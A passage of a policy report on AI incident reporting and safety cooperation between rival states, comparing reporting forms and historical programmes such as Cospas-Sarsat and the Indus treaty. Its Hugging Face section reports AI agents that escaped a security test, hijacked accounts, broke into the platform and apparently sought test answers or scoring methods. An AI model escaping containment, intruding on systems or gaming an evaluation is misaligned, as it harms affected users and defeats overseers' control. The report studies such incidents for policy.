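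| Deadline | None | Six hours after noticing | One hour for critical infrastructure, four for most others |
| Time and description | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harm | Type, severity and people affected | General description | Damage and likely further effects |
| Cause | Describes the system's role | General description | First analysis, with any clues to the attacker |
| AI model and its data | Separate fields | No separate field | No separate field |
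| Goes to | Whichever body a country chooses | CERT-In | Regulators, and police in some cases |

The two national reporting systems overlap quite well for an attack on a bank's AI system. Both would record when it happened, what it affected and roughly how. Neither has a specific field for the model's name and version, which another country would need most. Adding one would be an easy improvement.

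They cover other harms much less well. If a model advises a patient to take a lethal dose, no one has broken into a computer, so the advice may not count as an incident under either set of rules. India's technology ministry proposed a national database of AI incidents in its governance guidelines of November 2025. An earlier government report had urged that such a database not be used to punish those who report. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in 2024, calls on developers and technical bodies to share information about AI weaknesses and threats. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require companies to report illegal content to the authorities. But that category includes political speech that is legal in India, so the two governments would have to leave it out of any exchange.

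According to the paper's official text, the Global Partnership on AI approved the OECD form in December 2024 (OECD). India belongs to that partnership but China doesn't, so Beijing might object to a standard it had no part in writing. The two governments could avoid the argument by copying the half dozen fields they need into their own form, without the OECD's name on it.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

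The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, by OpenAI agents that had escaped from a security test, shows what such a form would have had to carry. Rescana, a security company, gives this timeline:

- 9 July: an agent tries to leave OpenAI's isolated environment.
- 11 July: the intrusion into Hugging Face begins.
- 13 July: Hugging Face contains it.
- 16 July: Hugging Face tells the public.
- 18–19 July: OpenAI finds supporting evidence in its own records.

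Hugging Face published a notice fairly quickly, three days after containment. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system that had reached some internal datasets and several credentials (the passwords and keys that give access to the company's services). The company had found no sign of tampering with the public models and was still checking whether partner or customer data was affected.

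People well outside the United States had reason to care, because Chinese companies publish open-weight models on Hugging Face and Indian companies download them. An altered file there could have spread to both countries. Anyone whose credentials might have been exposed needed to know within hours. The national emergency teams needed to know within about a day, to warn banks and ministries that use models from the platform. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports OpenAI's later disclosure that the agent had accessed four other services, so their operators were affected too.

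A minimal report on 13 July could have fitted on half a page:

- An AI agent had access to part of Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and the company has shut it out.
- It obtained some internal data and credentials.
- There is no sign so far that it changed any public model.
- Users should replace their credentials and look for unusual activity.
- Nobody yet knows who ran the agent.
- The next update will come within 24 hours, and this is the officer to call.

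None of this would help anyone repeat the attack. It includes no technical method, and the recipient could act on it immediately.

Parts of a first report would have been wrong, though. The agents had hijacked user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). Users who checked only for activity after 11 July would have missed the earlier activity. Accounts of the motive also changed. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test. In August METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored. A first report should therefore leave out motive, mark which facts are uncertain and promise corrections. Governments that punish each other for early mistakes will get later and vaguer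 reports.

That half page contains only a victim's warning. The admission had to come from OpenAI, which found its evidence about a week after the intrusion began. OpenAI's minimal report would have been even shorter, stating that the agents were its own, that they had escaped from a test, that it had stopped them, and which other services they had reached. Washington and Beijing announced a channel for AI incidents in September, too late for this case.

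Suppose the agents had come from a laboratory in Shanghai and the platform had been Indian. For that week, Indian officials would have known only that an unusually capable AI system had broken into an important company, and many would have suspected the Chinese state. Admitting the failure early would have been in China's own interest, since it might have prevented retaliation for an attack nobody had ordered. This is probably the best reason for a rival to report its own failures.

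India would still have to decide whether to believe the claim, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. Laboratories could make the claim easier to check by sending a hash of their test records to an outside body every day. If an agent escaped, the laboratory could show India the records, and a matching hash would prove that nobody had written them after the escape, though not that they were complete.

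## What happens to technical programmes when relations break down

If AI agents from a Chinese laboratory broke into an Indian company, an admission from the laboratory would be most useful in the first tense days, when either government might want to close the channel that would carry it. In the theoretical model, such a break had a fixed yearly probability, but programmes between the same two rivals can fare very differently in the same crisis. In May 1982 the United States let its general space agreement with the Soviet Union lapse in protest at martial law in Poland. But the two countries were still building a satellite rescue system together, and the Soviet Union launched its first satellite at the end of June.

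### The rescue satellites

The system, Cospas-Sarsat, finds people whose ship or aircraft is in trouble. A satellite relays the signal from their radio beacon to a ground station. The early satellites flew low and fast, so a beacon's frequency appeared higher as the satellite approached and lower as it moved away, like the pitch of a passing siren. The station used the timing of the frequency change to work out when the satellite was closest to the beacon, and how quickly it changed to work out how far to one side the beacon lay. From these it calculated the beacon's position, which a control centre passed to the rescue services.

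The Cospas-Sarsat programme began with a memorandum that agencies from the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and France signed in Leningrad on 23 November 1979. A month later Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. The United States restricted grain sales and boycotted the Moscow Olympics, but all four partners still ratified the memorandum in 1980. Levesque, the head of its secretariat, recounts the programme's origins in *Cospas-Sarsat 1979-2009* and thinks the project suited the Cold War because it had a humanitarian purpose and involved no exchange of money or transfer of technology.

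In September 1982 the new Soviet satellite helped rescuers find three survivors of a plane crash in British Columbia. Levesque recalls that the press coverage won over the remaining doubters. A year later a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. The four agencies still signed a new memorandum in October 1984, by which time the system had helped rescue more than 255 people.

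Under the 1988 Cospas-Sarsat treaty, the Soviet Union supplied two complete sets of satellite equipment, while the other two satellites combined American platforms with French processors and Canadian repeaters. Neither side had to put its equipment inside the other's satellites. If Moscow had left, the Western partners would have kept half the satellites, but people in distress would have waited longer for one to pass. The partners also left out a beacon frequency used mainly by NATO military aircraft, so the Soviet satellites carried no receiver for it.

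The four governments each pay for their own equipment and share the administrative costs equally. They make decisions unanimously, and each has named an agency to do the daily work. They can't sue each other if something goes wrong. A government that wants to leave must give a year's notice and try to arrange for someone else to take over its contribution.

The Cospas-Sarsat treaty took effect on 30 August 1988, according to ICAO's *The International Cospas-Sarsat Programme Agreement* (1988). Its first term was 15 years, and it now renews automatically every five. It therefore renewed in August 2023, eighteen months after Russia invaded Ukraine, without any Western government having to sign a new agreement with Moscow.

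Levesque calls the treaty the cornerstone of the programme's success and says it helped the programme survive the end of the Soviet Union. But the programme had already survived nearly nine years of the Cold War on memoranda between agencies, so the treaty can't be the whole explanation. It probably helped most with funding. Levesque reports that political pressure used to return whenever a partner had to approve a budget for new equipment, and that the treaty eased this pressure.

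Cospas-Sarsat has the clearest record of results of any programme between rivals described here. Its four parties are still Canada, France, Russia and the United States. It helped rescue 3,211 people in 2024 and at least 67,000 since 1982 (Cospas-Sarsat, 2026). It uses Russian navigation satellites alongside American and European ones, and in November 2022 it agreed to add rescue equipment on six Chinese satellites. In November 2025, Russia had two more weather satellites ready to join, according to Interfax's *Russia's Meteor-M satellites to be engaged in Cospas-Sarsat* (2025).

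### The space station

Russia and the United States depend on each other at the International Space Station. In 2022 the station relied mainly on Russian engines to raise its orbit and on American solar panels for most of its electricity. When the head of Russia's space agency hinted in February of that year that the station might fall without Russian help, NASA had no ready replacement for the engines.

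NASA suspended most contact with Russia after the annexation of Crimea in 2014 but exempted the International Space Station. It did much the same after the invasion of Ukraine. In July 2022 the two countries' space agencies agreed to fly astronauts on each other's spacecraft, so that both countries would have someone aboard the station even if one type of craft stopped flying. That December, the Russian capsule that had brought the American astronaut Frank Rubio to the station leaked its coolant. The crew moved Rubio's seat liner to an American capsule so that he could return in it in an emergency, and Russia sent up a replacement for the damaged capsule.

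Other joint space projects stopped. Russia withdrew its staff from the European launch site in French Guiana, where they had launched Soyuz rockets for paying customers. The European Space Agency ended its work with Russia on a Mars rover that needed a Russian rocket and lander, which delayed the launch from 2022 to at least 2028.

Partners can also come to depend less on each other if a crisis lasts. American cargo craft have since helped to raise the International Space Station's orbit, and in 2024 NASA hired SpaceX to build the vehicle that will bring the station down at the end of its life, which the partners had earlier planned to do with Russian craft.

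### The nuclear lists of India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations and to tell each other every 1 January where they are. They first exchanged lists in 1992 and continued doing so through the Kargil war of 1999 and the crisis after the 2008 Mumbai attacks.

The fighting of May 2025 also did not stop India and Pakistan from exchanging lists of their nuclear installations. Officials handed over the lists simultaneously in Islamabad and New Delhi on 1 January 2026, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). India's public broadcaster, News On AIR, confirms the exchange and counts it as the 35th in a row in *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). The two governments also exchanged lists of prisoners that day, although Rediff's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations*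 (2026) describes relations as being in a "deep freeze".

The exchange takes little effort, and its date is fixed, so neither side has to propose a meeting. Because both sides hand over their lists at the same time, neither can take the other's and then withhold its own.

The two countries have exchanged the lists on time for 35 years, but outsiders can't check whether they are complete, because the lists are secret and neither country inspects the other's installations. After the first exchange, some reports claimed that each country had left out an enrichment plant.

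### The Arctic Council and SAARC

The eight states with Arctic territory set up the Arctic Council in 1996 to work on the environment and sustainable development, and excluded military security from its mandate. Russia was chairing the council when it invaded Ukraine. On 3 March 2022 the other seven members suspended their participation in all meetings, and in June they resumed projects that didn't involve Russia.

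Russia has about half of the Arctic coastline, so the work that continued without it had a large gap. In 2024 Efrén López-Blanco and colleagues found that a network of research stations represented conditions across the Arctic less well when the Russian stations were left out. Work with Russia returned slowly after Norway took over as chair of the Arctic Council in May 2023. That August the members agreed on a procedure for making working-group decisions in writing, and in February 2024 they agreed to resume working-group meetings online. The Council survived but lost about two years of normal work.

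Norway and Russia still agreed on fishing quotas for the Barents Sea every year. Cod swim between the two countries' waters, so without an agreement each fleet could overfish the stock that both need. A joint permafrost study is also useful, but neither country loses a season's income if it starts two years late.

The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation (SAARC), whose eight members include India and Pakistan, makes all its decisions unanimously. In September 2016, gunmen killed 19 Indian soldiers at Uri, in Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and refused to attend that November's summit in Islamabad. Other members pulled out of the summit too, and SAARC leaders have not held one since they met in Kathmandu in 2014.

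SAARC still has a development fund, a secretariat in Kathmandu and a university in New Delhi. Its officials held some meetings, and in March 2020 its members promised money for a COVID-19 emergency fund, but Pakistan wanted the secretariat to control the fund, while India preferred to manage its own contribution.

A South Asian communications satellite shows that a regional project can continue after one rival leaves. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi proposed it in 2014 as a gift to the South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation (SAARC). Pakistan wanted to help build it but left the project, complaining that India would not accept a joint effort. India launched the satellite in 2017 for the other members, which received a useful service, but India and Pakistan did no work on it together.

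### The Indus treaty

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 had a much better record until 2025. It gives India the use of three eastern rivers and Pakistan most of the water from three western ones, which reach Pakistan through Indian-held territory. Each country has a commissioner, and the two exchange data and discuss new dams. They kept working through the wars of 1965 and 1971.

India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty in April 2025, after the attack at Pahalgam. IANS's *Indus Water Treaty Suspended Over Pakistan Terrorism* (2026) reports that India will not restore it until Pakistan "completely stops cross-border terrorism". Pakistan took the matter to an existing court of arbitration in The Hague, which held a three-day hearing in April 2026, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026). India did not take part in the hearing.

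On 31 August the Hague court ruled unanimously that the Indus Waters Treaty remains in force and that neither India nor Pakistan can suspend it alone. Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) reports that the judges rejected terrorism, armed conflict and changed circumstances as grounds for suspension. They also limited how much concrete India may pour at its Ratle dam until 90 days after a separate expert decides whether the design complies with the treaty. That decision is due in July 2027. India rejected the ruling (Sam, *India Rejects Hague Arbitration Award, Insists Indus Waters Treaty Remains Suspended*, 2026), and its terms had not changed by October (Business Standard, *The river in between*, 2026).

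Some flood warnings continued. In August 2025 India warned Pakistan of a possible flood on the Tawi river. An Indian official told The Wire that India sent the warning through its high commission because the treaty was in abeyance. Dawn (2025) reports that Pakistan's foreign ministry objected that the treaty required India to use the river commission. In July 2026 India promised to keep sharing data on high floods "on humanitarian grounds", according to Prokerala's *Baseless and technically untenable* (2026).

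These warnings may save lives, but the treaty requires regular exchanges of daily river readings. India now decides when a flood is serious enough to report, and Pakistan can't use an occasional warning to plan irrigation or check how an Indian dam is operating. Routine cooperation had also weakened before India suspended the treaty. The two commissioners are supposed to meet every year, but their last regular meeting was in May 2022.

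### India and China in BRICS and the SCO, 2020–2024

India's response to the 2020 clash in Ladakh was also selective. Two weeks later it banned 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok. Direct flights, which had stopped because of the pandemic, did not resume until 2025. Modi and Xi held no formal bilateral meeting between 2019 and October 2024, but both continued to take part in BRICS summits and attended the 2022 SCO summit in Samarkand.

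The technical work in BRICS also continued, at least formally. In July 2020, a month after the clash, research funders in the five member countries invited joint proposals on COVID-19. Each team needed partners from at least three members, so Indian scientists could apply with Brazilians and Russians without working with anyone in China. The satellite agreement of 2021 and the vaccine centre of 2022 followed, and the New Development Bank kept lending.

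India was less willing to host China and Pakistan. Chatham House sees India's virtual SCO summit in 2023 as part of an effort to keep its distance from the group. Meeting by video let India stay involved without bringing Xi to New Delhi. This was a reasonable way to keep the group going, but a video call between leaders does little to build trust among engineers.

Leaving either group would also have helped China. India is one of several large members of BRICS, and its absence would have made it easier for China to shape the agenda. In SAARC, India is by far the largest member, and the others could hardly hold a useful summit without it, so a boycott there was much more effective.

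### Four explanations

Four features might explain why some programmes survive: a narrow task, a quick benefit to both sides, each side's dependence on the other's equipment, and officials who can act without new political approval.

| Programme | Result | Narrow task | Quick benefit to both | Mutual dependence on equipment | Officials can act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cospas-Sarsat | Continued | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
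| Space station | Continued | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Nuclear lists | Continued | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| BRICS and SCO meetings | Continued | No | No | No | No |
| Arctic Council | Shrank | No | No | Partly | No |
| SAARC | Mostly stopped | No | No | No | No |
| Indus treaty | Suspended | Yes | Mainly Pakistan | No | Yes |
| Soyuz launches from French Guiana | Stopped | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

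A narrow task helps because it gives governments fewer things to quarrel about, but it isn't the only factor in whether cooperation lasts. India suspended the Indus treaty, which deals with one river system, while the space station has survived even though it supports research in many fields. The BRICS meetings also have a broad scope, covering almost every subject that governments discuss.

The idea that programmes last when both sides benefit quickly fits Cospas-Sarsat and the Barents Sea fisheries well. It doesn't explain the nuclear lists, which would be useful mainly in a war. The Soyuz launches are a stronger objection, because Russia stopped them even though they put Europe's satellites into orbit and Russia was paid for them.

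Dependence on each other's equipment probably kept the International Space Station partnership going in 2022. It did not keep Europe and Russia working together on the ExoMars rover, although Europe needed the Russian lander and rocket. India and Pakistan have continued to exchange lists of their nuclear facilities without sharing any equipment. Even Cospas-Sarsat, the satellite search and rescue system, is a doubtful example of dependence sustaining cooperation, because each side could have run a slower system by itself.

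The Indus treaty is the clearest evidence against relying on officials who can act alone. Its commissioners had a permanent mandate and needed no yearly approval, but their government could still order them to stop. A standing mandate therefore protects a programme from neglect much better than from a deliberate decision to end it. The space agencies, by contrast, needed approval from both governments to go ahead with the exchange of seats in 2022.

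How evenly the losses would fall on the two sides seems to matter more than any of these features alone. India is upstream, so it can suspend the Indus treaty while losing little immediately and worry Pakistan a great deal. China had a similar advantage over India when it withheld river data. If the United States and Russia had stopped cooperating on the space station, both would have lost a laboratory they had spent decades building.

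We can express this with the earlier model. Suppose that a government would lose L and its rival M if the government ended a programme, and that it counts a share r of the rival's loss as its own gain. It then gains by ending the programme if r is greater than L/M. To use invented numbers, if India would lose 1 and Pakistan 10, India's r has to exceed only 0.1. If both would lose 10, r has to exceed 1, so India would have to care more about hurting Pakistan than about its own loss. In a crisis r probably rises, which is why a one-sided arrangement can survive for decades and then stop within days.

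This explanation also doesn't fit the Soyuz launches well, because Russia gave up income to retaliate against Europe. It fits the nuclear lists only loosely. Stopping them would do little harm to either side, so a government would gain almost no leverage and might alarm other countries. The explanation was also fitted to these cases after the fact, and eight programmes are too few to test it properly.

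### The programmes that people forget

Programmes that survive are also easier to find. Cospas-Sarsat's secretariat publishes the programme's history and counts the people it has helped to save. Far fewer people remember the American and Soviet plan of the late 1970s to dock a space shuttle with a Salyut space station, which the two governments dropped before any flight. Suppose that half of all joint programmes end in a crisis, and that writers are four times as likely to describe one that survives. Then 80% of the programmes they describe will have survived, and a reader who counts cases will put the survival rate at 80% when it is really 50%.

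Some long-lived programmes have also faced little political strain. ABACC has worked for 35 years, but Argentina and Brazil have had no crisis in that time comparable to the clash in Ladakh.

A programme can also continue formally while the cooperation within it shrinks. SAARC's secretariat has stayed open without summits, and India still sends Pakistan flood warnings but not the regular river data. Officials could truthfully say that cooperation continues in both cases, so it is more useful to compare what each side contributes before and after a crisis, for example by counting river readings or projects with Russian participants.

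### How an AI programme would compare

A yearly joint evaluation of an open-weight model would be narrow in scope, particularly if it covered only bank fraud. A standing instruction from both governments would let testers begin each round without new approval. Neither country would need the other's computers, so neither could shut down the other's tests. However, either country could also leave the programme without losing its ability to test.

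The evaluation would resemble the nuclear lists more than the space station. If the teams exchanged hashes of their results on a fixed day, neither could change its results after seeing the other's. Ending the exchange would hurt neither government much, so threatening to end it would give neither much leverage.

During a crisis, the teams could easily test an old model that everyone already understood, or reuse last year's prompts, and still deliver a report on time while learning little. A team that couldn't provide new prompts and a full set of answers on a recent model should therefore have to report that it had missed the round.

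The evaluation also has no equivalent of the rescue of three people in British Columbia, so few voters would notice if it stopped. If a test found a flaw in time for banks to fix it, officials could use that to defend the evaluation when the next budget came up. The teams should therefore record such cases, even if they publish them later.

An incident exchange would bring benefits sooner, but share them less evenly. If Indian companies use many Chinese models and Chinese companies use few Indian ones, China would often be the first to know about a fault that puts India at risk. China could withhold warnings, as an upstream country withholds river data, and India could withhold its own users' reports in return. Whether that would restrain China depends on how many reports each side sends and how useful they are, which nobody can know until the exchange has run for a while.

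Officials would also need to judge each incident, and in a crisis they would probably ask a minister before telling a rival anything. The two governments could make some of these decisions beforehand by listing a few warnings that officials must send even if all other cooperation stops, such as a warning that an AI agent has escaped and is still attacking computers in the other country. Each warning would need only half a page and could go through an embassy if the technical channel had closed. India's flood warnings to Pakistan show that a government may send warnings this way even when it refuses to use the official channel.

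The contacts would also need regular testing. Cospas-Sarsat tests its links to the national offices that receive distress alerts, and requires a person to reply. In 2024, about 22% of the 165 offices tested answered half of the messages or fewer. Offices that had signed an agreement with their control centre generally improved. If some offices responsible for distress alerts miss test messages, an AI safety contact who hears from the other side once a year may well miss a real message.

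## Bilateral talks, allied networks and neutral hosts as alternatives

Even a contact who answers every test message can't help much if the escaped AI agent belongs to a company in a third country. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no BRICS or SCO government could have ordered the American company to stop them or explain what had happened. The best argument for leaving AI safety to the United States and China is that they have authority over most of the leading developers.

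### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. In their separate accounts of the talks, the United States raised China's misuse of AI, and China complained about American restrictions. The next official talks came 28 months later, under a different American president.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government recorded this in its own account of the meeting. The commitment did not change American nuclear policy, which had required a human in such decisions since at least 2022. It was slightly more significant for China, which had apparently not taken this position publicly before.

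Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start a new dialogue on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The dialogue began in New York on 20 September, during trade negotiations between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in a single sentence at the end. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that the officials discussed early warnings of potential threats.

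Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced the main written commitments. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

The White House published nearly the same commitments but wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese ministry wrote "AI". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. The difference could matter because a bank's chatbot that leaks customers' balances is an AI system but not a superintelligence. Stan also notes that the White House did not define "incident".

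American officials have since described the arrangement in more detail than either government has put in writing.

| Date | In writing | Only in officials' spoken remarks |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People must control decisions to use nuclear weapons | |
| September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | |
| 10 November 2026 | | The two sides will share methods for testing models and warn each other directly of serious incidents |
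| 19–20 November 2026 | An action plan for the whole relationship, still to be drawn up | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI |

Bessent made both sets of remarks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports the earlier ones, which would bring the dialogue close to joint evaluation if China confirmed them. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

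Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports the agreement on an action plan. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. Human involvement could mean approving every shot or only switching the system on. It is also unclear whether experts held a separate round of the AI dialogue in Shenzhen.

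The channel is too new to count as delivered or stalled. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. That assessment seems fair, because if an agent from a Shanghai laboratory broke into an American company, the two governments would at least have agreed in principle that one should call the other.

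The link to trade talks is a weakness. Bessent and He can make decisions quickly because both are close to their leaders, but they also negotiate tariffs, and a breakdown in those negotiations could end the AI dialogue too. The other weakness is that only the two governments receive the warnings. Indian companies also download models from Hugging Face, and a message from Washington to Beijing about tampered files would not reach them unless one of the two governments passed it on.

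### Whether a group can be better than its pairs

The thaw between Washington and Beijing has led some writers to doubt whether small groups matter much. Kumar's article for the Lowy Institute argues that bilateral relations still determine the framework of global cooperation, and that a small group works only as well as its members' relations with one another. Many of the Indo-Pacific's small groups grew out of the rivalry between the United States and China. If the two countries now manage that rivalry directly, those groups may lose their purpose. Kumar adds that governments are tired of overlapping meetings, and expects them to use bilateral talks for the most important matters and small groups for "targeted coordination".

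A joint test of a Chinese open-weight model is highly targeted coordination, so Kumar's argument leaves room for it. The claim that relations between pairs of members determine everything is too strong. Cospas-Sarsat has only four parties, and it found its first survivors when relations between two of them were terrible. India and Pakistan stayed in the SCO's anti-terrorist office after fighting each other in 2025. Groups can also help improve bilateral relations, since Modi and Xi began their reconciliation on the sidelines of a BRICS summit. But bad relations do appear to limit how much members will show each other, as in the SCO office.

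India and China could sign their own AI testing agreement outside BRICS. They would avoid the quarrel between Iran and the UAE, which is unrelated to AI testing but kept the BRICS foreign ministers from issuing a joint statement in May. Kumar reports that the UAE wanted stronger criticism of Iran, while Iran wanted the text to condemn the United States and Israel.

However, bilateral agreements between India and China have a discouraging record. China stopped sharing river data with India in 2017 and again after the agreements expired. A group might make withholding data harder, because a government that withheld its test results from India would also be withholding them from Brazil and South Africa, with which it had no dispute. This works only if every member receives the results at the same time. Otherwise, China could leave out India alone, as it reportedly did with the river data in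 2017.

### Starting among friends

Another approach is for states that already trust each other to work out the methods and invite rivals later. In the international network of safety institutes, for example, the American and Singaporean teams explained a gap in their scores because each was willing to share its code and logs with the other. Rivals who adopted the debugged methods would have fewer unexplained gaps to be suspicious about.

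Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, makes a related case for small supply chain coalitions in which each country provides something the others lack. Her example is photonic components for AI chips, where a French company specialises in substrates, an Israeli one in wafers, and an American and a Swedish company in lasers. Testing could work similarly, with one institute contributing skill in running hacking tests and another providing Kiswahili speakers.

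Even friendly governments sometimes restrict each other's access to technology and supplies. Liu recalls that Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, although both are American allies, and South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers. A network that relies on closed American models can also lose access suddenly, whoever its members are. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) gives a recent example. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until Washington lifted the controls.

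The more common objection is that an allied network leaves out China's models. The network named no Chinese models in its first two exercises. Its members could easily include some, because anyone can download Chinese open-weight models. American government testers downloaded DeepSeek's models in 2025 and reported that the most secure one complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models they tested.

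An allied network can measure Chinese models well, but it has more trouble getting anyone in China to accept the results. The American commerce secretary presented the DeepSeek results as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, which made it easy for Beijing to treat them as advertising for American companies. If a Chinese institute had run the same test and got 90%, its government would have found the result much harder to dismiss, and the developer might have felt more pressure to fix the model.

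Allied networks can also make cooperation with rivals harder. Washington leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that aims to secure the supply of AI chips, minerals and energy. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, warning that membership is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The immediate target was WAICO. Kazakhstan, a founding member of the SCO, had joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. It is not publicly known whether the State Department sent the letter, but a government with ties to both Washington and Beijing would have to take the threat seriously before hosting a Chinese testing team.

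### Brokers between rivals

If neither rival believes the other's tests, a third country might run them. Tran defends this idea most fully, arguing that trust in AI must come from auditors and certifiers because the models are so hard to explain. Existing tools mostly explain outputs after the fact, and different tools can attribute the same output to different causes.

Drug regulators have long had the same problem. They approved drugs without fully understanding why the drugs worked, relying on trials, phased approval and monitoring after sale. AI certificates could rest on similar procedures, but the United States and China are unlikely to accept each other's. A country with technical skill and good relations with both could supply certificates that both would accept. Tran suggests South Korea, Singapore and India, which keep their options open by delaying commitments, siding with different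 powers on different issues, and translating between competing sets of rules.

Singapore looks like the best of the three for a test involving India and China. It has led two of the network's exercises, borders neither country, and already hosts meetings that both attend. In April 2025 it brought together researchers from American companies, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, among others, to agree on priorities for safety research.

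A broker could run tests that rivals can't run on each other's models. Suppose a Chinese company lets a Singaporean team test an unreleased model on the company's own computers, and the team tells India only whether the model passed. India would learn something about the model without the company having to show it to a rival. But India would have to trust the team's skill and independence, and the company would have to trust the team not to leak.

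Independence is harder to secure, because a testing centre in Singapore would probably run on American chips. Brookings says the cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips planned by Noetra, a Japanese project, would remain exposed to American jurisdiction for the same reason. It also warns that Washington could attach conditions to sales of advanced chips to discourage projects it dislikes. If the State Department enforced the exclusivity in its draft letter, brokers would lose the freedom to deal with both sides that makes them useful. No government appears to have certified a Chinese model for Washington or an American one for Beijing yet, so brokerage remains mostly theoretical.

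Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that safety advocates should stop expecting middle powers to steer the superpowers. Leicht doubts that the EU could enforce its AI Act against an American developer once compliance became a heavy burden, because the company would ask Washington for help. In Leicht's view, campaigns that look like attempts to govern America from abroad also make AI safety less popular there. Leicht would rather see middle powers protect themselves against misuse, since criminals will target their populations and these countries can't regulate the models where they are developed.

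Leicht's objection is convincing about steering developers, since a Singaporean certificate wouldn't make OpenAI delay a release. But testing a model that anyone can download requires no influence over its developer. Such testing is also a form of the self-protection Leicht recommends, because a bank that knows how a model fails can guard against the failure. The objection therefore counts much more against grand plans for brokerage than against a modest testing service.

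### What the scientists' meetings have produced

Scientists can sometimes meet when their governments won't. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading researchers from China and Western countries, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University. The first four meetings each ended with a public statement.

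- Ditchley Park, England, October 2023: developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.
- Beijing, March 2024: AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their makers.
- Venice, September 2024: states should prepare together for AI emergencies and pay for independent research on verification.
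- Shanghai, July 2025: developers should show that their systems are safe before deploying them, and states should agree on red lines that others can verify.

These statements are more specific than anything BRICS leaders have signed, and the people who signed them understand the technology. They also had less to lose, because professors don't have to enforce the red lines they endorse. The dialogues have not produced a joint test or an exchange of incident reports. The scientists who put seismic stations around a Soviet nuclear test site in 1986 went further and brought home measurements. AI researchers could do the equivalent quite cheaply by having teams in Beijing and Montreal run the same test on the same open-weight model.

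Governments may already agree with the scientists more than their rivalry suggests. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from a Geneva security institute, finds that officials in very different countries worry about the same four dangers: escalating cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems their operators can't control. It also describes rules converging on testing before release and prompt incident reporting, and suggests a common reporting deadline of about 72 hours.

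That is encouraging, but most of the evidence is separate national laws and voluntary frameworks, so it shows that governments have had similar ideas, not that they will work together. Governments can also agree on a danger and still find it hard to test for jointly. Even close allies are reluctant to share test sets on cyberattacks and weapons. India and China would find it easier to work together on bank fraud, which isn't on the list.

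### The missing Americans

The most serious objection to BRICS as a venue for AI safety is that the United States isn't a member. American developers produced 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese developers 35, according to South Korean science ministry figures cited by Brookings. The strongest closed models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. BRICS testers could use those models only as customers, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't officially offer their services in China, Russia or Iran.

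The American government has much better access. GCSP reports that, under an order Trump signed in June 2026, agencies are designing a voluntary scheme that would let them examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. BRICS has no way to join it. If a new model can break into computers in a way no earlier one could, American officials may know weeks before the public.

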